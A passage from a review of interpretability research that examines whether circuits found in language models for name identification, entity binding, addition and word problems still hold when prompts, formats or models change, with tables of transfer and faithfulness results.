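Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model. Its logit difference fell to 1.23, and it preferred "John" 23% of the time. Performance did not drop when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra text alone did not cause the decline. The explanation had correctly identified a weakness. But the model was still right 77% of the time, which is better than chance, so it must do more than the three steps.

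In November 2024, another team ran the circuit in isolation on prompts that repeat the indirect object. It should have failed under the stated algorithm, but it did better than the full model. The team traced this to "S2 Hacking" (S2 is the second occurrence of the subject). In the isolated circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" much more than they do in the full model, so the Name Movers copy "Mary" rather than "John".

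The way researchers isolate the circuit helps explain this. The circuit consists of heads at particular token positions, and it includes the Duplicate Token Heads only at the second "John". In the full model, the same heads can also signal that "Mary" has occurred twice, and Wang and colleagues saw the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" too. Running the circuit alone replaces the activations at the second "Mary" with averages, which removes this conflicting signal and leaves only the signal that "John" is repeated.

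The circuit got the right answer by a different method from the one in its description. A faithfulness score cannot detect this because it compares only outputs, and the three steps in the description are a human interpretation of what the heads do. On the original templates, the described steps always lead to the same answer as the heads. Testing the interpretation requires a prompt on which the two would give different answers.

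In the same retest, a search for circuits on the new prompts found all the original heads again, with some additional connections feeding into them. The set of heads therefore transferred better than the algorithm did.

### 136 pairs of variants

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a much broader retest, using four tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides the indirect-object task, they used addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model must remember what belongs with what ("The cup is in box A, the coin is in box B. Box A contains the"). They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words, and left out models that did too poorly on a task.

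For each variant, they estimated how much every connection in the model mattered on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from related ones. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if, on another variant's prompts, it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts alone.

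| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. However, 101 of the 136 come from entity binding, so the overall result mostly reflects that category.

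A reader's sense of how much a prompt has been reworded is a poor guide to which circuits transfer. Changing the end of the apple prompt to "John was given an apple by" alters the grammar and reverses who gives and who receives. Yet the ordinary two-name circuit scored 0.55, 1.02 and 0.90 on such passive prompts in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama, close to the 0.52, 1.06 and 0.88 scored by circuits found on the passive prompts themselves. Replacing Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y" barely changes the sentence, but circuits failed to transfer in either direction in any of the three models.

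Entity binding produced the largest gap that Rai and colleagues highlight. They gave Qwen lists of eight items and varied which one the prompt asked about. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on first-item questions scored 0.27. The first-item circuit scored 0.80 on its own questions and between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh items, so most of the drop came at the eighth item. The eighth-item circuit did transfer to first-item questions, where it scored 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the circuit found on them.

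The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret than the seven complete failures. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. But some have more mundane causes. On the addition task, no circuit scored more than 0.03 below the target variant's own circuit, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way because scores on that task vary so little that even a gap of 0.03 exceeds the noise.

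A circuit can also fail the test because it was poor to begin with. GPT-2's circuit for prompts that mention Mary first scored 0.59 on those prompts and 0.52 on prompts that mention John first, a drop of only 0.07. It still fails because the circuit found on the John-first prompts scores 0.85 on them. The Mary-first circuit's low score on its own prompts suggests that the search missed something, not that the model switched mechanisms.

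The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence that a model handles two versions of a task differently. Four come from the indirect-object task, including the three with "Person X", and the other three all involve the eighth item in a list. For two pairs, the smaller of the two shortfalls exceeded the noise by less than two percentage points, so the exact count of seven is uncertain.

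Even these circuits shared many connections. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The seven pairs overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48. By comparison, two circuits found on different halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.026. So when a circuit fails to transfer, the model usually still uses many of the same connections, plus some important ones that the circuit lacks.

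### Why a faithful circuit may contain two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also mixed prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than ablating everything. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Someone who saw only those last two scores might conclude that Llama performs both tasks in the same way.

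The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither.

Suppose, for example, that half the prompts rely on one set of 1,000 connections and half on another. A search that averages importance over all prompts will rank both sets highly, and it can keep both if it is allowed 2,000 connections. The circuit then contains the mechanism each prompt needs, so it scores well on all of them. In Llama, which has about a million connections, a 5% circuit can include 50,000.

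High faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour on the test prompts, but not that every part of it is used on each prompt or that one algorithm describes it. Even within a single task, a researcher who pools 15 templates and searches once could easily find a faithful circuit that combines different mechanisms for different templates.

Mixing tasks does not always produce a combined circuit. With a cruder estimate of importance, the Llama circuit from the same addition and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore say only that merging can happen unnoticed.

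Their remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. Without using labels, this grouping mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two with random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it mainly finds the clearest differences.

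### Different templates, different circuits

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) doubt that collecting enough templates can solve the problem. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts instead of averaging over them. Their tasks included subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups.

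Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the prompt template in the indirect-object task and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. This may be consistent with the November 2024 retest, which found the same heads on its new prompts, because that retest compared heads, while Wu and colleagues compared the connections between components. A model can use the same heads but connect them differently, so the list of heads may transfer even when the connections do not.

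Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase the task in endless ways. This matters for anyone who wants to control a model by intervening on a circuit. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when they patched it into another.

They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have few nonzero weights, use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount. Circuits may overlap more because sparser models have fewer parts to use, in which case the increase is not evidence of a shared algorithm.

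A circuit with good average faithfulness can score terribly on single prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute these extreme scores mainly to division by a small number, which would make them weak evidence of hidden mechanisms. If changing "book" to "books" shifts the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is the ratio of the two shifts, 21 instead of 1, although they differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely harmless, unlike the variation between templates.

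One proposal is to define a task as the set of prompts on which a model uses the same circuit. A circuit would then apply throughout its task by definition, but researchers would have to work out which prompts belong to the task, and nobody has a principled way to predict that.

### Many circuits for the same prompts

Even with the wording fixed, a search may find different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the combined total. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. With every other connection set to zero, each of the two circuits they found gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 100% of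 prompts.

Repeating the search gave 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit needed only three connections, and for each one, the search could find another good circuit without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid account among many, not *the* mechanism. They distinguish these alternative circuits from the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which become active only after damage.

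A sceptic could reply that the search creates circuits rather than discovering them. GPT-2 small has over 32,000 connections, and an optimiser free to switch off any combination of them can probably find many circuits that score "Mary" above "John". Accuracy is also an easier standard to meet than matching the gap between the model's scores for the two names.

The results give this reply some support. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit can do the task alone, so either the 96 connections it shares with the first circuit matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes. In both cases, a circuit's ability to do the task alone is weak evidence that the intact model does the task that way.

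### Stability as a sign of generalisation

How much a circuit changes between versions of a task might be informative. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) proposes that a model which has properly learned a task should use the same circuit for all of its subtasks. He scores every connection by how much removing it hurts performance, which avoids having to choose a cut-off for which connections belong to the circuit. He then compares the rankings for two subtasks using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical.

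Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and tested them in Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks formed a single family, which suggests they share some machinery. At 0.6, they split into about five families. Problems with a longer first number, such as 5,210 + 34, fell into a different family from problems with a longer second number, such as 34 + 5,210. Accuracy also differed between a subtask and its mirror image, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

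More stability is not always better, because some changes in wording change the answer. Sun gave phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, logical expressions with and without parentheses. In an expression such as "not (not True)", the parentheses cannot change the answer, but the model used measurably different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40% when he added them. When expressions also contain "and", parentheses can matter. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "not True and False" is false. A competent model should treat these two forms differently, and phi-1.5 did so while its accuracy held steady.

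The third case is closer to a realistic task. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b judged whether sports statements were plausible, such as one about the footballer Santi Cazorla scoring a touchdown. Asking the models to write a chain of thought raised their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. However, Sun had no natural subtasks for this material, so he divided the questions into five groups at random. As he acknowledges, this measures how much the circuit varies between samples of the same kind of question. It cannot show whether the models reason about football and basketball in the same way.

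In all three cases, stability and accuracy moved in the direction Sun expected. He did not intervene to make a circuit more stable and check whether accuracy improved, so the link remains a correlation. It could still be a useful warning sign, because if a model's circuit changes between two forms of a task that should be equivalent, an evaluator has a reason to test both.

### From one model to another

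Rewording tests use the same model throughout. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the choice of name. Not all of these heads attended to the two names, so even this closely related model seems to do something more complicated.

By Trott's criteria for calling two mechanisms the same, the function has carried over in such a case, at least roughly, but it is unknown whether the connections have. In his own test, Trott used ten English stories to follow previous-token heads through 16 training checkpoints, and he also found regular differences by size. The heads appeared earlier, developed faster and ended up more selective in larger Pythia models. A claim about one model might therefore need to be adjusted for size before it carries over to another.

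Trott expects mechanisms to recur if they deal directly with tokens and clearly help predict the next one. His main candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The indirect-object circuit contains induction heads, where they instead point to the first "John". On this view, the circuit's standard parts should be easier to find in other models than the whole circuit.

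Any such comparison also depends on being able to rerun the original work, because a retest that fails due to a software problem doesn't show whether the explanation transfers. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to check 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them produced by other agents, by running their code. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often a problem such as a missing package or mismatched data shapes.

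### How far the rewording goes

The variants in these retests remain close to the originals. The longest entity-binding prompts list eight items, and the indirect-object and entity-binding tests, except for the sports questions, ask the model to fill in a single word at the end. This is partly because Rai and colleagues patch activations from one prompt into another, and their method requires prompts with the same number of tokens. They tested addition only in Llama because the other two models split most of the numbers into several tokens and did poorly at the task.

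A failed retest is informative despite these limits. If a circuit breaks when "Mary" becomes "Person Y", there is no reason to expect it to explain how a model keeps track of people in a long email thread. A successful retest is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that an explanation still holds after a change a researcher thought of, in a sentence the researcher wrote. The tests of arithmetic neurons across number formats and of a vector linked to tool calls vary the setting in other ways. None of the rewordings here requires a model to find the relevant sentence among thousands of others, determine for itself that it needs a name, or use the name in a later step.

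## Arithmetic, from bare sums to word problems and code

The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds by turning numbers into angles, but it was trained only on modular sums. Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict ordinary text, and ordinary sums don't wrap around. If the same trigonometry appears in them anyway, the explanation transfers across a much larger difference than the one between "Mary" and "Person Y".

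Part of it does appear, since several groups have found that language models represent numbers partly as repeating patterns. They disagree about how a model adds two such numbers, and at least five accounts exist. The easiest way to compare the accounts is to work through 36 + 59 under each.

### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. They phrased each sum in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model got 99.74% of new sums right. They then applied the model's final output step to each layer's contribution alone, to see which answers that layer made more likely. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same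 remainder as the right answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93, which is 108, one MLP raised the scores of all the even numbers.

A preference for even numbers is a wave that repeats every two numbers. Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves, found strong short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with long waves that rise and fall slowly over the whole range. For 36 + 59, the long waves would favour numbers near 95. The wave with period 2 favours odd numbers, the one with period 5 favours multiples of 5, and the one with period 10 favours numbers ending in 5, so 95 is the only number that fits all of them well.

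Zhou and colleagues then filtered out the long or the short waves and measured the model's accuracy.

| Waves removed | From MLPs only | From attention only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the two roles. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

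The short waves come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on the addition data alone, it didn't develop these waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% when trained this way, but 100% when they gave it number embeddings (the input vectors for each number) from a pretrained model and trained only its other weights.

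This complicates efforts to learn about language models by training small ones on the same task. A transformer trained on ordinary addition would have learned a different mechanism from the one in the pretrained model. Modular addition was the better guide, perhaps because its sums wrap around, which forces a model to get remainders right.

### Numbers on a helix

The fine-tuning leaves some doubt about what models do without it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three pretrained models as they were: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In all three, the residual stream at a number's token roughly follows a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix:

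helix(a) = C · [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The first entry places the number a on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle, with positions repeating every T numbers. C is a fitted matrix that maps these nine values into the model's activations.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these dials, as the modular-addition network does, a method known as the Clock algorithm. On the dial of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after a full turn, the position of 5. On the dial of 100, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every dial but different positions on the line.

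To test the fit, they took a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix for the right number. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the entire activation.

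Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. When they replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted trigonometric functions, the neurons kept roughly three quarters of their performance.

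The biggest gap is that nobody has isolated the middle step, which turns two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but they could not find that computation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the toy network either. Some one-layer transformers do modular addition by another trigonometric method, known as Pizza, so finding circles before and after the step does not show how the model performs it. The representation has transferred from the toy network, and it is plausible to infer that the algorithm has too.

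The helix for the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses modified or additional methods. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had come to the opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They gave the models bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in all four operations. In Llama-3-8B they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, then narrowed the later MLPs to about 200 neurons per layer for each operation, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

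Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands, and many of the plots had simple patterns. One neuron that is active on 226 − 68 responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. On 36 + 59, neurons for answers in the nineties, odd answers and multiples of 5 would probably all contribute. Each would also raise the logits of many wrong answers, but the model would output 95 because its logit would get the largest total increase. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", distinct from both an algorithm and a memorised table.

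Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied. Accuracy fell less on other sums. It fell further when the researchers picked neurons to match a particular sum. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned rules to 91% of the important neurons, but these labels are loose, because a match required only about 60% overlap between the sums that activated the neuron and the sums the rule covers. The model had more relevant neurons, on average, for sums it got wrong than for sums it got right, although they had expected it to fail where it had too few. On the sums it got wrong, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

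Unlike the modular-addition network, Pythia-6.9B showed no sign of grokking and accumulated its heuristics gradually.

### Digit by digit, and two paths in Claude

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons in Llama-3 models that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. These models read and write a number such as 347 as a single token, so there is no obvious reason for them to work digit by digit, as a pupil does when adding on paper.

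The test gives the model 347 + 231 (answer 578) but replaces the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (answer 773). If the columns are independent, only the units digit should change, giving 573. In Llama-3-8B, such interventions changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

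This account is weak on sums that need a carry, such as 36 + 59. The units give 5 and the tens give 8, so without a carry the answer would be 85 instead of 95. Baeumel and colleagues left carries out of their main experiments. In a follow-up, they copied the units neurons from 347 + 415, which needs a carry, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. The model shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which has both. They conclude that some other mechanism probably handles carries.

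How a model does arithmetic also depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it is about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, it has a large group of neurons for the hundreds and a smaller group for the tens, which fades before the last layers. It has none for the units, because it can compute that digit in a later pass.

The fifth account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 in the units and promotes answers ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. Combining the two removes the need for an explicit carry, because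 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 to any estimate from 91 to 99.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

These findings largely describe the same mechanisms in different ways. A neuron that responds to even answers shows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could contribute to a long wave. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even answers among those for the units digit and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 among those for the hundreds digit, although they inspected only a small selection. The two paths in Claude match the division between long and short waves.

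The accounts conflict on which components do the computation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders in GPT-2 XL mainly to attention. In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention mostly moves the numbers into place and the MLPs add them. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since only GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned. The accounts also differ greatly in how many neurons they involve. Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, whereas the digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B include about 60%. But Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons by how well their activity distinguished between digit sums, which is closer to probing than to ablation, so many of these neurons may not affect the answer.

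The dispute over whether there is an algorithm at all is harder to settle. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in about 74% of cases. Misreading the dials could cause this error, and so could slightly wrong rules for size. A dropped carry would also cause it, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the units added up to more than 10.

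The two descriptions could both be right at different levels. Since Kantamneni and Tegmark could model many GPT-J neurons as reading from the dials, a heuristic neuron may be one small part of a Clock. But calling a method an algorithm implies that it works equally well for any pair of numbers, and none of the models meets that standard. To tell whether the cause is noise in a general method or the lack of one, researchers would need to find the missing middle step.

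### The same sum in words and in code

Users are less likely to type "36 + 59 =" than to describe a baker who had 36 loaves and baked 59 more. Two studies from 2025, both summarised in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), suggest that models need additional mechanisms to read such a problem. Mamidanna and colleagues found a sparse set of attention connections that carries the operands to the last token. This set worked on simple text prompts but failed on word problems and code. Cheng and colleagues found that models first represent the operation a word problem requires, in an abstract form that stays the same when the wording changes, and then carry out the calculation.

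Naganna and colleagues asked whether the heuristic neurons themselves are the same in bare sums, word problems and Python code. They used three Llama-3 models without instruction training, and wrote every prompt so that the next token had to be the answer. The format clearly matters to the models, as the share of 2,520 multiplications that each got right shows:

| Model | Bare sum | Python code | Word problem |
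|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The models do better on at least one other version of the problem than on the bare sum, even though the bare sum looks simplest. A study that uses only bare sums may therefore underestimate what a model can calculate.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers for each format by patching them one at a time, then selected those near the top of all three rankings. In Llama-3-8B, they kept these shared neurons and replaced the other MLP neurons in those layers with their average values. Keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more. Removing only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, whereas removing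 the same number of random neurons made little difference.

They then tried to repair mistakes. They looked for sums that Llama-3-8B solved in code or in a word problem but got wrong in bare form, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, activations from word problems corrected about 90%, but those from code gave less consistent results. Copying the activations of random neurons instead corrected almost none of the failures.

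Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that a failure in one format reflects the state of that circuit. The first claim is well supported, but the repairs are weaker evidence of why the model failed. By the later layers, a run that is about to answer 95 contains neurons that already promote 95, and copying them into another run of the same sum makes that run answer 95 too. This shows that the rest of the model uses these neurons the same way in both formats. The original mistake may still have arisen much earlier, for example because the wrong operands reached the last token. Naganna and colleagues also describe repairing only failed bare sums, not failed word problems.

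The neurons' roles carry over only partly. Naganna and colleagues labelled each shared neuron separately in each format, using the rules from Nikankin and colleagues. In Llama-3-8B, a neuron's labels in two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average (1 would mean identical labels). Only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, though this was far more than expected by chance.

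These findings are compatible with the two from 2025, because the shared neurons are in the later MLPs, while the connections that failed on word problems are in attention. When Naganna and colleagues kept only the shared neurons, they left attention and the first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B intact, so the model could still read each format as usual. In all three formats, layer 19 was the first at which a probe could identify the right answer most of the time, which is consistent with different routes leading to a common last stage. For arithmetic, then, the explanation of how the model calculates the answer transfers between formats, unlike the explanation of how it reads the problem.

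The design favoured this outcome, though. Every prompt stopped just before a number, and the researchers looked only at the last position and the later layers, where any model has to determine its next token. They chose neurons using only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the selection did not reflect how it processes problems it gets wrong. Every answer was a single-token number from 0 to 999, and every word problem needed just one operation.

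### Several steps without writing them down

A model that handles two-number arithmetic can fail when a third number is added. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) examined GPT-NeoX-20B, which does well on two-number sums. On the larger of these sums, the right answer becomes prominent only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. On three-number problems such as 75 + 16 − 48, the model scored at most 12% on every combination of plus and minus.

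They suspect that too few of the operands reach the last token. In 62% of the three-number problems, at most one operand ever became the top prediction when they decoded the residual stream after an attention block. But the same method usually finds only one operand in two-number sums, which the model gets right. The other number must be present in a form that the method misses, and the same could be true of the longer problems.

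Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, avoided this uncertainty by training a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of equations modulo 23, such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b". The model has to give c immediately.

When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model learned to work step by step. Trained on chains of up to five equations, it scored 100% on those lengths, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven. Patching showed that the model computed each result at the end of its equation, then used it in the next equation at a deeper layer. The model failed completely when the researchers limited attention to the current equation, but its accuracy recovered quickly once attention could reach the previous one.

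Shuffling the equations in the training data was enough to prevent this. The new model solved only about 40% of five-step problems, even when the test presented them in the right order. Its mistakes depended on where the variables stood:

1. In "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b", the model can ignore the letters and chain the numbers with their signs. This gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct.
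2. In "a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b", subtracting a reverses the signs of 6 and 2. The answer is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, and simple chaining no longer works.

Accuracy on five-step problems in forward order was 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. Guessing among the 23 possible answers would also give about 4%. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the drop, since about a quarter of the training equations subtracted a variable. The model trained on ordered equations did only slightly worse on problems with these subtractions than on those without, even at seven steps.

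The step-by-step mechanism was therefore real, but it depended on a fixed template. Experiments on ordered equations alone would have given good causal evidence for a method that the same architecture did not learn when the order varied. Premises in ordinary text do not come in a fixed order, so the model trained on shuffled equations may be the closer analogy to a language model.

Lin and colleagues tested four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the same weakness by having them answer three-step problems without writing out any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two. The order of the equations mattered much less. GPT-4o also did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps alone cannot explain the drop.

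The researchers could observe only these models' answers, not their activations. The pattern fits number-chaining, but it also fits a model that works through the steps and often gets signs wrong. It therefore cannot identify the mechanism, whereas patching did for the small GPT-2.

### Whole word problems

School word problems require a model to read a story and do several steps of arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, searched for circuits for such problems in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also found circuits for three-number sums written in digits, the same sums written in words, spelling out a sum without solving it, and several grammar and vocabulary tasks. Each circuit contained the 2.5% of connections that mattered most.

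In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in digits scored 0.53 on sums in words, almost as high as the 0.57 scored by the circuit found on sums in words. It also scored 0.80 on the word problems, compared with 0.99 for the word problems' own circuit. This looks like a clear case of transfer from a toy task to a more realistic one.

Results from the spelling-out task cast doubt on that reading. Its circuit involves no calculation, yet it scored 0.78 on the word problems. In Llama-3.1-8B it did better than the arithmetic circuit, with 0.69 against 0.60. A circuit for matching verbs to their subjects scored only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. The arithmetic circuit may therefore carry over a general ability to pick up numbers from a prompt and produce one, rather than the ability to add or multiply. Some of the overlap may also come from fixing the size of the circuits. When Kisako and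 colleagues made each circuit only as large as it needed to be, the spelling circuits transferred less well to other tasks.

Kisako and colleagues also tested whether models work out the order of operations separately, such as that the multiplication comes first in "6 + 2 * 5". The Qwen3-8B circuit for identifying the first operation scored only 0.24 on actual sums, compared with 0.60 for the arithmetic circuit. They suggest that the models may calculate several terms at once instead of following the steps a person would, which would fit the number-chaining in the shuffled GPT-2.

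The word-problem circuits are weak evidence about how models solve word problems, because the models, which had no room to write out their working, answered only 11% to 37% correctly. The faithfulness score measures how much higher a model scores the right answer than the answer to an altered problem, and it can be high even when the model's top choice is something else. Each altered problem also kept the story and changed the numbers, such as 10 eggs a day instead of 16, so patching could not detect the parts of the model that work out from the story what to do with the numbers.

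## Logical, factual and commonsense inference in pretrained models

Word problems and many questions without arithmetic require working out which statements matter and how they fit together. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, made an early attempt to find this process inside language models. They represented the correct solution to each problem as a tree, with the useful statements at the bottom and the conclusions above them, and tried to recover the tree from the model's attention.

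Hou and colleagues tested whether a probe could pick out the statements that belong in the tree and then assign each one to a level. The probe's only input was the attention from the end of the prompt to each statement in each layer, averaged over heads. The researchers scaled both scores so that 0 is the probe's score on a model with random weights and 100 is perfect.

The synthetic task was to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, with a separate GPT-2 fine-tuned for each k from 1 to 8. The natural-language tests used LLaMA 7B, prompted with four worked examples, on two kinds of problem. In ProofWriter, the model must decide whether a statement is true, given short English facts and rules. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

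| Task | Model's accuracy | Score for finding useful statements | Score for their level in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-th smallest number | 91–99.6% | 77–94 | 88–98 |
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95% | 45 | 93 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86% | 9 | 80 |
| ARC, tree of depth 1 | 56% | 97 | 62 |
| ARC, tree of depth 2 | 55% | 96 | 53 |

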